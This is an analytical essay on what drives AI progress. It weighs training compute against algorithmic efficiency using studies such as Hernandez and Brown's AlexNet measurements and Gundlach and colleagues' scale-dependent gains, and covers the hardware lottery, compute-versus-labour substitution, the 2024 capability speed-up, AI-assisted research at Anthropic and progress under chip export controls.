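Compute also seems to help large models less. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 among the major developers' smaller models and by 0.47 among their larger ones. A model at 50 percent would reach 75 percent with the first increase and 61 percent with the second. Less accurate compute estimates for large closed models could explain part of this gap, so it isn't clear evidence of diminishing returns.

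### Compute for practice and for thinking

The scaling laws above describe training a model to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. A model can also use more compute when answering a question, by writing a longer chain of reasoning or making several attempts.

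Letting a model attempt a problem repeatedly can bring large gains at first. If it solves the problem in 5 percent of independent attempts, ten attempts will include a correct answer 40 percent of the time, and a hundred attempts will include one more than 99 percent of the time. Someone or something must still recognise the correct answer, and more attempts don't help if the model never solves the problem.

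The chess results show how performance improves with more computing power at inference, because chess programs use that power to look further ahead before each move. OpenAI reported a similar pattern for language models in September 2024, when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for time spent reasoning. The charts had no numbers on the compute axes, so outsiders couldn't work out how much a tenfold increase in compute improved accuracy.

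Training compute alone is a poor predictor of how well reasoning models perform. Mertens and colleagues left ten of these models out of their analysis because they had no data on the compute used for reasoning. When the ten were included, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, although it was still the largest factor. This result is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that new post-training methods could replace about nine tenths of the pre-training compute.

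Extra reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by only about 3 points in OpenAI's preferred harness. However, the games left little room for a higher score, so this result is weak evidence about how much extra reasoning helps on harder problems.

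## How much progress came from better algorithms, and did hardware help to find them?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and tracking the training compute needed to reach it. A network from 2019 could match AlexNet's accuracy with less than a fortieth of the training compute. Record scores don't isolate this kind of progress, because a new record usually combines a better method with more compute.

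### Matching AlexNet with less

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, fixed AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. This was 79.1 percent, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. They retrained AlexNet and a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and calculated

training compute = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes needed to match AlexNet

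EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It took 22 times fewer passes through the images, and each pass took half as much arithmetic. The compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient.

The factor of 44 depends on some small choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have cut the factor to 30. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often made the later networks look two to four times as efficient, with hardly any effect on their final accuracy. But designers had tuned the later networks for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, so more tuning could have raised the factor.

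This method can only measure progress after someone has reached the chosen level. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown guess that the advances behind a new ability may be worth a factor of 100 or more, which is a reason to think that 44 understates the progress in image recognition.

Progress was faster in translation, where the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 network with 61 times less compute. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a 2015 image-recognition network more accurate than AlexNet, fell tenfold in four years, almost the same pace as for AlexNet.

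Hernandez and Brown also estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency by OpenAI's estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. OpenAI's figure relies on the doubtful estimate for AlphaGo Zero, so the 7.5 million is doubtful too.

In 2013 Katja Grace compared progress in algorithms and hardware over several decades in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. For chess and Go, she estimated how much each doubling of hardware improved play and credited the rest to software. She found that in many of these fields, algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. She warned that the estimates were probably optimistic, because people tend to measure problems on which progress is fast.

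One of these fields allowed a cleaner test, because old versions of its software still run on new machines. The software solves mixed-integer problems, in which some of the unknown quantities must be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, its speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, according to data that Hernandez and Brown used to extend Grace's work. That is a speedup of nearly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold for Moore's law. The head of a company that sold such software designed the test, so he had a reason to make progress look fast, but a gap of several hundred-fold is hard to explain that way.

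### Language models: threefold a year, or tenfold?

The best-known estimate for language models is that the compute needed for a given performance fell almost threefold per year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. It comes from a 2024 analysis of data on hundreds of models, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for newer models' tendency to use more compute could cut the 22,000-fold total by about a factor of ten.

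Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. A single test covers too narrow a range of ability, so they combined 38 tests and 179 models on one scale, by fitting

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent.

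Next they separated compute from algorithms with a second formula:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three families of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, per year.

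The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only four models per family. When k is smaller, compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. The first two LLaMA families give yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, but LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but found no good reason to drop it.

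The central estimate is still plausible. It implies that better methods account for slightly more than half of the 0.55 units per year by which the capability of the best models rose. If training compute grew 4.5-fold per year, it would have added 0.168 × ln 4.5, or 0.25 units per year, which is almost exactly the rest.

| Source | Performance held fixed | Period | Fall in compute needed, per year |
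|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation | 2014–2017 | 4× |
| Anson Ho and others, 2024 | Text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores on 38 tests | to 2025 | 6× (1–50×) |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as an algorithm. Estimates based on text prediction cover only pre-training, while test scores also rise with better post-training, such as the methods behind reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two estimates for the whole process: 3.5-fold and tenfold per year.

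The estimate also depends on the choice of models, because the most capable model of its time isn't always the most efficient. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b instead of the highest capability, their central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold per year. Training compute for models since 2024 is also mostly guesswork. Algorithmic progress is estimated as the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute figures also distorts that estimate.

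### Old methods on new machines

Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on every machine. If new methods only work well with a lot of compute, hardware and algorithms are not separate causes, and there is no single answer to how much each contributed.

AI Impacts' *Research topic*, an outline of research projects that could help forecast AI, proposes two direct tests. In one, an AI researcher would use modern knowledge to solve a 1980s problem on 1980s hardware. In the other, someone who knew only the methods of the 1970s or 1980s would use modern hardware to try to match modern results. AI Impacts guessed that each test would take about 2,000 hours and rated both among its most valuable projects.

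Running the tests together would show whether the gains multiply. Suppose modern machines alone improve a result tenfold, and so do modern methods alone. If the two together improve it 100-fold, their gains are independent. If they improve it 1,000-fold, the modern methods depend on the modern machines.

Nobody seems to have fully tested both modern methods on old machines and old methods on modern machines. Andrej Karpathy came close on a small scale in 2022, when he reran LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network. In chess, a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues ran plain backpropagation, an old method, on a graphics card, and it did far better than people had expected. So better algorithms and better hardware can each help without the other, but we can't tell from these examples how strongly the two interact.

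### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested this interaction for language models. They could use modern machines, because training a small network today takes as little compute as training a large one did years ago.

Researchers started with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, such as the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) or the function inside each unit. Each time, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes since 2017 each saved less than half the compute. Together with the move to transformers, these changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads a text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

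For advances the researchers didn't test, they used published estimates: a factor of 2 for models that route tokens through sub-networks, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying by these factors brings the total to about 76-fold, almost 300 times less than the 22,000-fold in the 2024 analysis.

The missing factor seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that loss falls faster with compute for transformers. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a lower one it needed 29 times as much. If reducible loss is proportional to compute^(−a) for LSTMs and to compute^(−b) for transformers, then

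transformer's advantage ∝ (transformer's compute)^(b/a − 1)

If b is a fifth larger than a, for example, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 1.6.

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Balancing network size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplies this by 3.7, a gain that also grows with scale. All the other improvements together multiply it by only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 7 of the 2024 estimate. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

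This is the best available evidence that hardware and algorithms depend on each other, but the large numbers are extrapolations. The biggest transformer had 29 million parameters. Trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla was, it would have taken about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 requires extending the curve about 100,000-fold. Over that range, a small error in either slope would greatly change the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the slopes by 25 percent, the two scale-dependent advances still accounted for most of the gain. But they acknowledge that more careful tuning of LSTMs could narrow the gap, since few people have studied how to scale them.

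This result can be right even though Hestness and colleagues found that better designs hardly change the slope, because they didn't compare LSTMs with transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with one that lacked the improvements made since 2017, the slopes were nearly identical, so perhaps only rare changes of design alter the slope.

If efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured pace of algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Transformers with routed sub-networks seem to become 63 percent more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, simply because developers train them with more compute. But the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured against that baseline there is no yearly progress. Extending the first trend could therefore overestimate future gains over current models.

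Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress might slow substantially if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have looked for methods that work best at large scale, and found them, because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for improvements at a fixed scale and find more of them than the historical record suggests. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because compute kept growing throughout the period they cover.

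### The hardware lottery

Hardware can also determine which methods people take seriously. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is backpropagation, which dates from the 1960s. LeCun combined it with convolutional networks in 1989, but most researchers didn't accept deep networks until about two decades later. She attributes the delay largely to CPUs, which pass data to and from memory through a single narrow channel. Multiplying large matrices soon fills that channel.

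Some companies and laboratories built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s. Hooker says that most of the ones that worked were suited to programs that manipulate symbols, then the dominant approach to AI. Later chips for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for their development. GPUs succeeded because sales to video game players had already paid for theirs.

The story fits the experiments from 2009 to 2013, in which researchers got much better results from old methods once they had GPUs. But Hooker exaggerates when she writes that training networks with multiple layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible". LeCun and colleagues' check-reading network had several layers and was in use by 1998, years before anyone trained such networks on GPUs. Researchers also had other reasons to prefer kernel methods, including a shortage of labelled examples. Slow hardware was one of several causes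 of the delay, and probably a large one.

The hardware lottery complicates the claim that cheaper compute leads people to better algorithms, because cheaper compute of one kind mainly helps methods that suit it. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to recognise rotated objects better. They use operations that don't fit chips built for multiplying large matrices, and researchers struggled to train them on those chips. Capsule networks might have failed on any hardware. But if a better idea failed because it didn't suit the available chips, nobody would know, and today's GPUs might be speeding up the search for algorithms in one direction while slowing it in others.

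### How much compute does an invention take?

Testing a new method requires training networks with it, so researchers need compute to develop methods as well as to train the final model. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute this research has needed. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, he added up the compute used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

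Many of the 36 algorithmic improvements took little compute to develop. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. Google had used about 160 times as much to train its translation system GNMT the year before. Nine of the improvements took almost no compute, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and need only a short test. Half would still have been possible if nobody could have used more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

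However, inventions are taking more compute to develop. Excluding the nine that took the least, the compute used grew 2.5-fold per year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). The FLOP/s that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold per year, so researchers were spending more money as well as buying better chips.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His data support this for the past, but they include only experiments reported in papers on successful ideas. They leave out failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale, and inventions that companies keep secret. The missing larger tests matter most if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the advantage of some methods grows with scale. Such a method may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a laboratory with little compute could invent it and then drop it.

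Companies behave as if experiments were very valuable. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

### Could more researchers replace more chips?

A shortage of chips matters less if good researchers can choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. Whether they can do this has become an urgent question because AI systems may soon supply a lot of research labour, while chips take years to manufacture.

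Economists describe the choice with the elasticity of substitution, σ (a different quantity from the function σ above). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the standard formula

research effort = (γ K^r + (1 − γ) L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight of compute. Suppose both weigh equally and a laboratory increases its labour 100-fold with the same chips. With σ = 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. With σ = 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and no amount of labour could more than double it. Compute is then a bottleneck.

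Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If laboratories responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute and labour can replace each other. This simple comparison gave σ = 2.58, so labour could easily substitute for compute.

But a test of a new method may need to be nearly as large as the leading models, and those kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it allowed, and estimated σ = −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

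The data are too weak to choose between these answers. They consist of only 27 observations, one per company and year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The worst problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, and the second estimate depends on how that number changed. They acknowledge that the assumption could be badly wrong.

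Cunningham and colleagues compare the growth of research inputs with the growth of algorithmic efficiency instead. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold per year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If efficiency also tripled each year, then

return to research = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

so a given percentage increase in research inputs eventually brings about the same percentage increase in efficiency. By this estimate, steady algorithmic progress has required exponential growth in research inputs, including compute. It doesn't say what would happen if only one of the inputs stopped growing.

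AI could change this by doing the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues asked under what conditions better AI would speed up algorithmic progress without more people or chips. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's published version of the scale that combines many tests. In their model, progress would speed up this way only if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 percent.

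They estimate that each one-point increase in a model's score has raised productivity by about 9 percent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for programmers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. They think the staff probably overestimated the benefit. Research also speeds up less than the staff's work does, because people still have to wait for experiments.

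The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimated benefit of 9 percent, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grows sixfold per year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, while research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 1.6 and the threshold falls to roughly 9 percent, the same as the estimated benefit. If efficiency grows tenfold per year, the threshold falls to about 7 percent. The disagreement over algorithmic efficiency is therefore large enough to change whether the estimated benefit exceeds the threshold.

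The difference between researchers and compute is also becoming less clear, since AI systems that do research run on chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models compute only as a source of research labour, and notes that the need for experiments could still hold back progress.

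Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test: give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and measure how much progress they make. They expect this to be expensive and suggest, as a cheap alternative, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

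## Does progress speed up when compute grows faster?

Faster growth in compute probably speeds up progress, but there is little evidence for this. A good test needs periods in which compute grew at clearly different rates, and a measure of progress that covers all of them. Training compute has mostly grown steadily, and its one large change of pace, around 2010, came before anyone kept a suitable measure. Progress on the main benchmarks has sped up since 2024, but growth in total training compute doesn't seem to explain it.

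### Thirty years at one million instructions per second

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) argues that AI improves at about the same pace as researchers get access to faster machines. His main evidence was the period from 1960 to 1990, when computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful but the machines available to AI programs stayed at around one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Funding was tight and the number of research groups grew, so laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In the early 1980s many groups paid $100,000 for a Vax that ran at 1 MIPS. A few years later a workstation of that speed cost about $10,000, and by 1990 a personal computer that fast cost $1,000.

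After 1990 the computing power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so a 1-MIPS machine would have needed almost five years.

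Moravec compared chess programming with the rest of AI. Computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines throughout those thirty years because they wanted the publicity. Chess programs kept improving while most of AI, in his view, stood still.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Robin Hanson (1998) doubted that this comparison was fair. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought these fields needed fast computers, and had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. If they were right, faster machines would have helped chess much more than the rest of AI. Moravec replied that they had made a "giant mistake", because most human intuition is unconscious and requires both enormous computing power and terabytes of knowledge. Even on his view, hardware alone would not have been enough.

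Hanson also asked whose computer mattered for progress. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed progress up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model, in which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year and human-level AI needs a million times the power of a workstation. With 1,000 researchers, the necessary hardware arrives in year 20. If funders keep only ten researchers and give each a computer 100 times as powerful, it arrives in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the discoveries in time, because discoveries take a lot of trial and error, and some luck. In his view, faster hardware brings the earliest possible date forward, but progress also depends on how many ideas people can try.

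AI Impacts recommended looking for cases like this, in which hardware stayed constant and then improved sharply, but warned that they would be hard to interpret. Moravec's case is hard to interpret because he had only a list of achievements, not a measure of progress across AI, and because some important work happened during the standstill. For instance, backpropagation had its first practical successes in the mid-1980s.

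The standstill may not have affected the leading projects much either. At the rate Sevilla and colleagues found for milestone models before 2010, training compute would have grown about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. That rate comes from only 19 models, but it suggests some projects kept up with the general growth in computing power even if the typical laboratory didn't.

### What steady growth predicts

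A simple model makes the claim easier to test:

yearly rise in capability = a × (growth of log compute) + b × (growth of log algorithmic efficiency)

With base-ten logarithms, growth is measured in orders of magnitude per year. The constants a and b are the gains in capability from a tenfold increase in compute and in efficiency, respectively.

In this model, steady exponential growth in compute keeps the first term constant, so progress is steady. Progress accelerates only if the growth rate of compute rises or something else changes.

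Chess fits this prediction well. According to Moravec, the best programs rose steadily from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. That is 0.17 orders of magnitude per year, the same rate at which training compute grew before 2010. The programs gained about 46 rating points per year, or 270 for each tenfold increase in search. Thompson and colleagues' regression gave a similar figure of 242. But the growth rate hardly changed, so chess can't show how a change in that rate affects progress.

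Around 2010, the growth rate of training compute rose from about 0.17 to 0.63 orders of magnitude per year. The expected speedup in progress depends on how fast algorithms were improving at the time. The table assumes that algorithms improved equally fast before and after 2010, and that a tenfold gain in efficiency is worth as much as ten times the compute (a = b).

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute, orders of magnitude per year, before 2010 | After 2010 | Predicted speed-up |
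|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.63 | 3.7× |
| 1.7× | 0.40 | 0.86 | 2.2× |
| 2.8× | 0.62 | 1.08 | 1.7× |
| 6× | 0.95 | 1.41 | 1.5× |

The two terms may also affect each other. The speed-up would be larger than in the table if better hardware helped researchers improve algorithms, and smaller if they used more compute in place of better methods. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, pointed out that software also affects hardware use, since programs that divide work among many machines let researchers use more hardware.

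Hardly any measurements from before 2010 can test these predictions. The MNIST digits are one of the few benchmarks that neural-network researchers used both before and after the change, but by 2010 the best networks made so few errors on them that they had little room to improve. The main measures of progress used today start in 2019 or later.

Image and speech recognition improved a great deal after 2010, as the model predicts. But other things had changed too. AlexNet, for instance, learned from about 1.2 million labelled images, 24 times as many as Krizhevsky had in 2009.

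### The speed-up of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the first measure that shows a speed-up. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. The analysts fitted two straight lines to these records, allowing one change of slope, and tried 5,000 dates for the change. The date that fit best was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it, almost twice as fast. When they repeated the analysis on random samples of the data, the speed-up was between 1.3 and 3.1 times in 90 percent of the results, and the date was between March 2023 and August 2024.

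These results describe the data well but can't determine the date or shape of the change. The method requires the two lines to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump, and a jump in late 2024 could appear as a bend several months earlier. Ho and colleagues, who developed the scale behind the index, also note that real accelerations may be gradual.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later models. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall, though several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record score had risen by 14 points per year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their line was already almost 5 points above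 the other, which is about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

The second measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need rather than how long the agent works. The tasks are mostly in software.

In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon doubled about every seven months since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024, which is more than twice as fast. The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI, gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as 129 days. When Epoch AI looked for a single change of slope in the METR data, it found one in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40 percent. METR also considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the leading models have reached that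 range.

### Faster on which tasks, and on which scale?

Both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers have worked hard to improve, partly because a program can check the answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also built an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code with no outside tools and only five attempts. Progress on that index showed no sign of speeding up. The index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would have been easy to miss, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every ability has improved faster.

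Whether progress sped up can also depend on the scale used to measure it. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares Epoch AI's index with IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. If it doubles every seven months, progress is steady when measured in doublings but accelerates when measured in hours.

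A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't produce a sharp bend at a particular date. An abrupt change in late 2024 would therefore be much harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual acceleration would. Seventeen records, many with wide margins of error, are too few to be sure which happened.

### Did compute growth speed up too?

The compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, and public estimates show no sign of faster growth around 2024. It grew roughly fourfold per year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although it probably took less compute to train.

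The total doesn't show a large change in what developers used compute for. Before reasoning models, they used very little for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it many times over without adding much to the total. Epoch AI's estimates assume that reinforcement learning took ten times as much compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, while total training compute rose by only about 40 percent.

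This kind of growth can't last. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. A hundredfold increase brings it level with pre-training and only doubles the total compute. After that, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In a forum comment, Popst suggested on similar grounds that the recent acceleration may be temporary, because companies are expanding compute-heavy methods from very low starting points.

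The speed-up of 2024 is therefore evidence against the claim that progress speeds up when total training compute grows faster. The claim could still hold for compute in the stage of training that seems to have brought most of the new gains, because compute did grow faster there. But the extra compute and the new methods arrived together, so the data can't separate their effects.

### A second speed-up, inside one company

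AI systems that help with research could also speed up progress, even if compute grew no faster. They are unlikely to have caused the 2024 speed-up, because according to Popst, the first models that really helped researchers came out in late 2025, about 18 months after Epoch AI's index began to rise faster.

They may explain a later speedup. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including scores for unreleased models, and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the capabilities index rose by about 15 points per year before October 2025 and about 29 since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

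METR was confident that the current speed-up was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its rough guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI in research. In the simple model, this means the compute term hardly changed, so the term for everything else must have grown a great deal. If compute had provided a little under half of the earlier 15 points, as Ho and colleagues' figures suggest, everything else would now be contributing 2.7 times as much as before.

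Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up also fell to 1.4-fold when METR added other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic had been behind in 2025 and was catching up. METR warned that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

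If METR is right, progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute, though faster growth might still be enough to speed it up. The AI research assistants also run on chips, so Anthropic may have sped up its research partly by using more compute outside the final training run.

### Progress with restricted chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. If the rate claim is correct and these controls slowed the growth of compute at Chinese companies, their models should have improved more slowly. The scores in Epoch AI's table allow a rough comparison. The last column shows how long after the first higher-scoring model each Chinese model appeared.

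| Chinese model | Released | Score | Record at the time | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 150.3 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 158.6 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 4 |

Chinese developers progressed about nine tenths as fast as the overall record. From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points per year and the record by about 13. DeepSeek's own models gained about 10 points per year up to August 2026. If the comparison starts in May 2024, with DeepSeek-V2, the rates are 15 points per year for the best Chinese models and 16 for the record.

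This is weak evidence about whether progress speeds up when compute grows faster. A company with a tenth of the chips could still increase its compute at the same rate as the leaders, in which case the model would predict a constant gap, not slower progress. The controls affect the growth rate only if they tighten or if Chinese companies run out of alternatives, such as older stock, less powerful chips and data centres abroad.

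Comparing models whose training compute is known fairly well provides a more direct test. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, was trained with 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, used only about 4.2 × 10²⁴ but scored 17 points higher. That is a gain of 15 points per year, about the pace of the overall record. Between the two models, the METR time horizon listed by Epoch AI rose from 5 minutes to 54, doubling about every four months.

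Kimi K2 Thinking also scored within one point of Grok 4, which came out four months earlier and used over 100 times as much compute. But Kimi's time horizon was only half as long, 54 minutes compared with 110, so the index may overstate how close the two were. In the US, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored over 14 points more than GPT-4 with a quarter of the training compute, two and a half years later.

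These cases show that models can improve quickly for more than a year without more compute for their final training runs. But their developers could copy methods that others had found with much more compute, and train on text from larger models. If the leading companies' compute stopped growing, progress at the companies that follow them might slow too.

### When everything rises together

Over the last fifteen years, compute and the abilities of neural networks have both risen steadily, and a chart of one against the other looks like strong evidence. It would look like that even if compute had no effect. Suppose that both follow straight lines over time t:

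log compute = p + q × t

score = r + s × t

Solving the first equation for t and putting the result into the second gives

score = (r − s × p/q) + (s/q) × log compute

so the score is a perfect straight-line function of compute. The price of a cinema ticket, if it rose by a steady percentage each year, would predict the scores equally well. Controlled experiments show that compute does improve results, but a correlation between two trends can't show how much of the progress it caused.

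A better test of whether compute drives the pace of progress is whether progress is faster in years when compute grows faster. AI Impacts thought it would be suggestive if the two stayed proportional while hardware progress varied. Because compute has grown steadily, researchers have few years of faster growth to compare, and other things usually changed in those years too.

AI companies can spend their revenue on chips, researchers or data, so all three tend to grow together. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

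Moravec's evidence has the same weakness. The standstill he describes was also a period of scarce funding, and the recovery after 1990 came with a fast-growing computer industry as well as faster machines.

### If compute grows more slowly

Growth in training compute will probably have to slow eventually, because the total computing power of AI chips sold has recently grown only about 2.5-fold per year. In the simple model, using Ho and colleagues' central estimates, compute growing 4.5-fold per year accounts for a little under half of progress. Applying that share to the recent pace of 14 points per year on Epoch AI's index gives the following rough forecasts of how a slowdown would affect progress.

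| Growth of training compute per year | Points per year if algorithms keep improving as before | Points per year if algorithms slow down in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 14 | 14 |
| 2.5× | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| None | 7.6 | 0 |

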